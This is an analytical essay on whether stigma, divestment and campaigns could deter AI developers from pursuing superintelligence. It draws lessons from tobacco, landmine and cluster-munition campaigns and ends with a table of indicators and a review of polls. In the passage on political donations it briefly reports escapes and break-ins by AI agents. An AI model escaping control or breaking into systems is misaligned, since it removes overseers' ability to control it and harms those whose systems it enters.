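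Safety pledges are harder to answer because they give campaigners part of what they asked for. The Frank Statement was one, since the tobacco companies promised to cooperate closely with public health officials. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make voluntary commitments on testing, security and transparency. Two years later Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues graded 16 companies on whether they had publicly shown that they were keeping these commitments. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have good security that they haven't made public, so the grades measure disclosure as much as conduct.

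A pledge graded that way is useful to campaigners because outsiders can measure how far the developer falls short of it. Pledges harm a campaign most when journalists and trustees treat announcing a pledge as fulfilling it.

### What has blunted these responses

Cigarette companies had paid to create doubt about the harms of smoking, and their own internal documents did the most to defeat it. In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed about 4,000 pages from Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco, and the University of California published them online. In 1998 Minnesota's lawsuit forced the companies to release millions more pages. Campaigners could then quote the executives instead of arguing about epidemiology. Later, governments that joined the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty agreed to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests.

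Protecting AI employees who disclose risks would bring internal evidence to light sooner than the leaked Brown & Williamson papers did for tobacco. Universities could also insist that any contract with an AI developer let researchers publish without the developer's approval.

Critics of Leading the Future weakened it by drawing public attention to its donors, which cost them far less than matching the donations would have. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash among OpenAI's staff, and that another large donor, Ron Conway, came to regret giving. The network received no new donations in the third quarter. *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026) reports that by October even the industry's biggest tycoons were holding back because their money might hurt a candidate more than it helped. This is the clearest case so far of stigma changing what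 AI executives do, although escapes and break-ins by AI agents in the preceding months had also turned voters against the industry.

Suing has been the best defence against boycott laws. The American Sustainable Business Council, a business group, brought the case that ended SB 13. Campaigners who organize consumer boycotts in the United States can also rely on an older precedent. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped buying from white merchants, who sued the NAACP and won more than $1 million in a state court. The Supreme Court overturned the award in 1982, holding that the Constitution protects a nonviolent political boycott. The ruling gives much less protection to investors who compete with each other.

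Calvin and Johnston responded to OpenAI's subpoenas by describing them publicly. Within a day, Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and said he might be risking his career by saying so. Not every group will have a sympathetic insider. A campaign can prepare by finding a lawyer and buying liability insurance before it names any company. It can also disclose its donors and refuse money from rival developers. Staff should assume that opposing lawyers will one day read their messages.

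Smaller investors have attracted less retaliation than Norway's oil fund. KLP, a Norwegian pension company, sold its Caterpillar shares in June 2024 for much the same reason, and the US government made no comparable protest. If several pension funds of that size divest first, an angry government will have no obvious target, and larger funds will be able to cite their example when they consider divesting.

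Landmine campaigners answered the national security argument with the support of retired military officers. In April 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces against Iraq in 1991, told President Clinton in a full-page newspaper advertisement that a ban would be both humane and militarily responsible. A Red Cross study of 26 conflicts found that mines had seldom been decisive. Clinton still refused to sign the treaty in 1997, citing the defence of South Korea, but other countries' armies gave up the weapon. Opponents of superintelligence have a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs among their signatories, and could ask him and other retired officers to explain whether a country would be safer with a system its generals could not control.

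## Judging whether the stigma has taken hold

Human Rights Watch, which wrote the landmine letters, helped found a coalition against cluster munitions in 2003. These are bombs, shells and rockets that open in the air and scatter many small explosives, some of which fail to go off and can kill people years later, as landmines do. In 2016 Textron, which assembled the last cluster munitions made in the United States, announced that it would stop. Campaigners who had been pressing its investors claimed a success. It is hard to tell whether their campaign caused the decision, and anyone judging a campaign against AI developers will have the same difficulty.

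### Cluster munitions and the money behind them

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring the weapons. Mines Action Canada (2026) counts 112 member states. The United States never joined, so Textron, a Rhode Island conglomerate that also owns Cessna and Bell, was free to make cluster munitions.

In March 2007 Belgium became the first country to ban banks and funds from financing companies that made cluster munitions. The law exempted index funds and loans for projects unrelated to the weapons. It also required the government to publish a list of the companies, but years later the government still hadn't.

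From 2009, PAX published its own annual list of producers and the financial institutions that invested in them. By 2017, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*, 88 institutions had policies against such investments and ten states had laws against them. Norway's oil fund had excluded Textron in 2009. But Textron still had investors in 2016, when PAX listed 49 institutions with about $12.4 billion in the company, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions*.

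### Why Textron stopped

Textron's *Form 8-K* (2016), filed with the US securities regulator on 30 August, attributes the company's decision to stop making cluster bombs to "reduced orders". Textron relied on foreign customers, whose purchases needed approval from the administration and Congress, and it said that "the current political environment has made it difficult to obtain these approvals". The filing does not mention investors. The decision was part of a wider cost-cutting plan that also merged Textron's Jacobsen mower business with its specialized vehicles business. A spokesman still called the weapon "smart, reliable" and fully legal, according to ARY News' *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* (2016).

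Other evidence supports Textron's account. *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* (Abramson and Jensen, 2016) reports that the Pentagon had budgeted no new money for the weapon since 2007, which left buyers such as India, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. Saudi Arabia used it in Yemen in 2015, and Human Rights Watch found examples that had failed to scatter or explode. In May 2016 the Obama administration suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia, and in June the House of Representatives came within twelve votes of making the suspension more durable. Textron's board acted about three months after the suspension.

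The timing fits investor pressure less well, because PAX had been naming Textron for seven years. Textron's filing doesn't mention investors, but that proves little. A company doesn't have to list every reason for a decision, and few chief executives want to tell shareholders that activists changed their minds. Textron also faced public pressure. Human Rights Watch (2016) describes protesters chaining themselves to its front doors in April and a petition with more than 3,000 signatures.

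The best evidence that investors mattered comes from Orbital ATK, which made a key component for Textron's weapon. It wrote to PAX to say that it had stopped making the part, and told a number of investors and financial firms too, so it presumably thought its investors cared. But it would have lost Textron's business anyway, so the letter is better evidence of how it wanted to present its exit than of why it left.

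Stigma most plausibly contributed through governments, because members of Congress became reluctant to approve sales after the reports from Yemen. Even this is uncertain, because Human Rights Watch (2016) thought the suspension was a response partly to civilian suffering and partly to the fear that Saudi Arabia was breaking the terms of American export law. Investor pressure may have made the decision easier for a company that was already losing orders. Only two American companies were involved and both depended on the same product, so researchers have no similar firm that escaped the campaign to compare them with.

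### After the exit

Demand for cluster munitions came back. Between July 2023 and October 2024, the United States announced at least seven transfers of them to Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). In September 2025, Israel signed a three-year contract to make the weapons for the Pentagon, although it had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped production. Handicap International (2026) reports that in August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a planned transfer of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch (2026) says the United States and Turkey have disclosed plans to send them to Ukraine.

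Eighteen countries still produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to, and campaigners found evidence of new production in nine of them in the latest reporting year. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

The ban has held much better among its members. Campaigners have confirmed no case of a country using, making or transferring the weapons after joining. UN News (2025) reports that 18 countries have stopped production and all but Argentina are now members. This doesn't prove that the convention changed members' behaviour, since the countries most willing to give up the weapons were the most likely to join.

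In Textron's case, later events favour the simpler explanation. If stigma had ended American production of cluster munitions, the Pentagon would probably have been slower to buy them from Israel. Campaigners have found no new production in the United States, but they have found signs that the government plans some. If the Pentagon asks Textron to make cluster munitions again, the company's answer will be better evidence about stigma than its 2016 filing.

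### What press attacks do to arms makers

Studying many companies avoids some of the problems of a single case. *Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries* (Durand and Vergne, 2015) tested whether arms makers were more likely to sell arms businesses after the press attacked them. It also looked at attacks on a company's peers, separating peers that made the same kinds of weapon from those in other branches of the industry.

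Attacks on the company itself had the largest effect, followed by attacks on its closest peers and then by attacks on other arms makers. This order supports the idea that stigma spreads by association, and suggests that naming one AI developer could put some pressure on the rest.

The result is limited because critics may target companies whose arms businesses are already in trouble, and those companies may be the most likely to sell anyway. A sale also counts as a success in this kind of study even if the same work continues under a new owner, which doesn't achieve what people who want the work to stop are after.

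DesJardine, Sadri Karami and Samei (2025), in *How Common Owners Contain the Costs of Media Disapproval in Controversial Industries*, found that some investors counteract the pressure of media criticism. The study covered 151 arms makers and 2,827 critical articles published up to 2016. After a company was criticized, investors who already owned its competitors bought more of its shares. These were mostly index-style investors, and they reacted mainly to criticism from politicians and officials. The more shares they bought, the less the company moved out of the arms business over the next two years.

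DesJardine and his colleagues think these investors want to stop one company's concession from putting pressure on the others they own. Their evidence for the last step is fairly weak, since chance alone would produce a result that strong about one time in twenty. Growing arms makers may attract both critics and investors, although the researchers adjusted for size and market share. If DesJardine and his colleagues are right, campaigners should worry about the big index managers, which hold shares in every listed American developer. Such a manager might dislike a pause at Microsoft alone, even if a pause at all the developers would make the rest of its portfolio safer.

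### Eight signs to watch

A campaign that decides in advance what would count as success is less likely to take credit for weak sales it didn't cause. The table lists eight signs of stigma and a threshold for each. The thresholds are judgements, set high enough that ordinary business reasons alone would seldom meet them. "None known" means that no public example has come to light, but private refusals could easily have gone unnoticed.

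| Sign | What to measure | Where to look | Threshold | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public renunciations | Frontier developers whose boards give up superintelligence | Filings, board statements | Two developers | None known |
| Exclusions by large funds | Funds above $100 billion that give superintelligence as the reason | Published exclusion lists | Ten funds in three countries | None known |
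| Borrowing spreads | Extra interest on developers' bonds compared with similar firms' | Bond prices | 25 basis points for a year | No comparison known |
| Pay premiums | Extra pay for the same job at a developer | Pay surveys, visa filings | 7%, after allowing for scarce skills | No usable data |
| Refusals by buyers | Institutions that reject a supplier for pursuing superintelligence | Tenders, purchasing policies | Ten, including a national government | None known |
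| Opinion polls | People who would stop development even if a rival country might continue | One question, repeated yearly | 60%, two years running | 58% oppose building it, but no known poll adds the rival |
| Euphemism | How often each company uses "superintelligence" or a substitute | Filings, job adverts, speeches | Use halves in two years while the work continues | No count known; Meta and Microsoft have teams named after it |
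| Law | Bans on building superintelligence or financing its developers | Statutes | One country that has a frontier developer | None known; American politicians have proposed bans |

By this measure, any stigma attached to pursuing superintelligence does developers little harm. OpenAI has come closest to renouncing the goal, stating that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control, but it would judge for itself whether building it meant losing control.

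The renunciations, exclusions and refusals deserve the most weight because each requires someone to give something up and say why. Bond spreads are harder to interpret, though they look more objective. According to the divestment calculations, investors owning between a third and half of all wealth would have to refuse to invest in a company before its cost of capital rose by 0.25 percentage points. AI companies are also borrowing so much that lenders might demand higher interest for that reason alone. A fairer test would compare the interest rates on two data centre loans to the same company, one for a site reserved for training frontier models and one for a site serving ordinary cloud customers.

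Events can also move share prices enough to hide the effect of a stigma. *The market dynamics of military conflict* (2026) finds that arms makers' shares gained about 10 percentage points more than expected after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That gain reflected the war, so campaigners could not have used it to judge the stigma attached to making weapons.

The pay threshold is the low end of the Swiss estimate for industries that people consider immoral. The US government publishes the salaries that employers offer to workers on H-1B visas, but these figures leave out shares, which can be most of a researcher's pay. A survey could give a better estimate by asking engineers who turned down the developer for another job how much more it would have had to pay them to accept.

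### What the polls show

*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the most direct poll question so far. In late September the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered American voters about AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Of those voters, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it.

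Other polls find that most people want AI development to slow down but fewer want it to stop. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Of those polled, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had similar results. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports another poll, in which eight in ten also wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

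The gap between 58% and 30% probably comes mostly from differences between the questions. Someone who opposes superintelligence when the only choices are "support" and "oppose" may choose "slow down" when a poll offers that option. Quinnipiac also asked about "powerful AI systems", a broader category than superintelligence.

It is too early to identify a trend. The Future of Life Institute's 64% came from a differently worded question, so the later 58% isn't evidence that opposition has fallen. The institute called for more surveys by independent researchers. On AI in general, Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that in March 55% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Quinnipiac found 53% in September, after the warnings from Anthropic's staff. Those warnings seem to have changed few minds on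 this question, although people can fear extinction and still expect AI to help them in daily life.

Even a large majority in a poll would not establish a taboo. In a survey published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran. Nearly 60% approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to save about 20,000 American soldiers. The nuclear taboo may therefore depend more on what presidents and generals believe than on public opinion. The survey also shows why pollsters should include a trade-off in their questions. For superintelligence, the obvious one is that China might build it first, and asking about that would give a much better idea of how firm the 58% is.

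### How the signs can mislead

A fund can divest for show by selling a small holding in Anthropic, announcing that it has acted on superintelligence, and keeping much larger holdings in Alphabet and Microsoft. Campaigners should ask what proportion of its investment in frontier developers the fund gave up, and whether it will also refuse to buy new shares and bonds. PAX's lists did part of this for cluster munitions by publishing the amount still invested in producers alongside the number of policies against such investment.

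Company language is also easy to misread. The useful evidence is a change in what a company calls the same work. Textron's announcement called its product a "sensor-fuzed weapon" and never a cluster bomb. That name is older than the campaign, so it was not a euphemism adopted under pressure, though it sounds like one. Similarly, Anthropic's preference for "powerful AI" is weak evidence of shame, because the company has long avoided the word "superintelligence".

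A company might rename a superintelligence team because its engineers were embarrassed by the title, or because a fund's exclusion rule mentioned the word. Either would show that the company had noticed the campaign, but not that it was doing anything differently. Researchers could check by comparing the team's budget, staff and computing before and after the renaming.

Text analysis would make this judgment less dependent on anecdotes. *Discursive struggles and contested stigma extensions* (2025) uses software that sorts news coverage by topic, together with close reading, to trace the stigma on American tobacco companies from 1980 to 2016, and identifies three phases. The same method would work on coverage of AI developers and would be particularly useful for separating criticism of superintelligence from the many other complaints about these companies.

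Stigma over other harms is the most likely to give campaigners false hope, because a developer could answer most of those complaints and still build superintelligence. Americans are turning against data centres, but mostly over water, power and the character of their neighbourhoods. Ellmen lists carbon emissions, addictive social media and job losses among the reasons sustainable investors are rethinking their technology shares, along with doubts about whether people can control AI. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but 52% were more worried about people using AI to cause harm, compared with 33% who were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

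Campaigners can guard against this by recording the reason given for each refusal and counting only those that mention superintelligence. They should also look at each kind of company separately. Vergne (2012), in *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations*, found that arms makers with other lines of business drew less disapproval. Disapproval of superintelligence might therefore show up at Anthropic and OpenAI well before Microsoft or Alphabet, and an average across all of them would hide it.

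The checklist can also miss stigma. American banks and some pension funds have legal reasons not to admit that they consider a developer disgraceful, and Anthropic's suppliers have commercial ones. An independent researcher could ask lenders, trustees and insurers for their reasons in confidence and publish only the totals. The survey would need to start soon and use the same questions each year to show whether the answers change.
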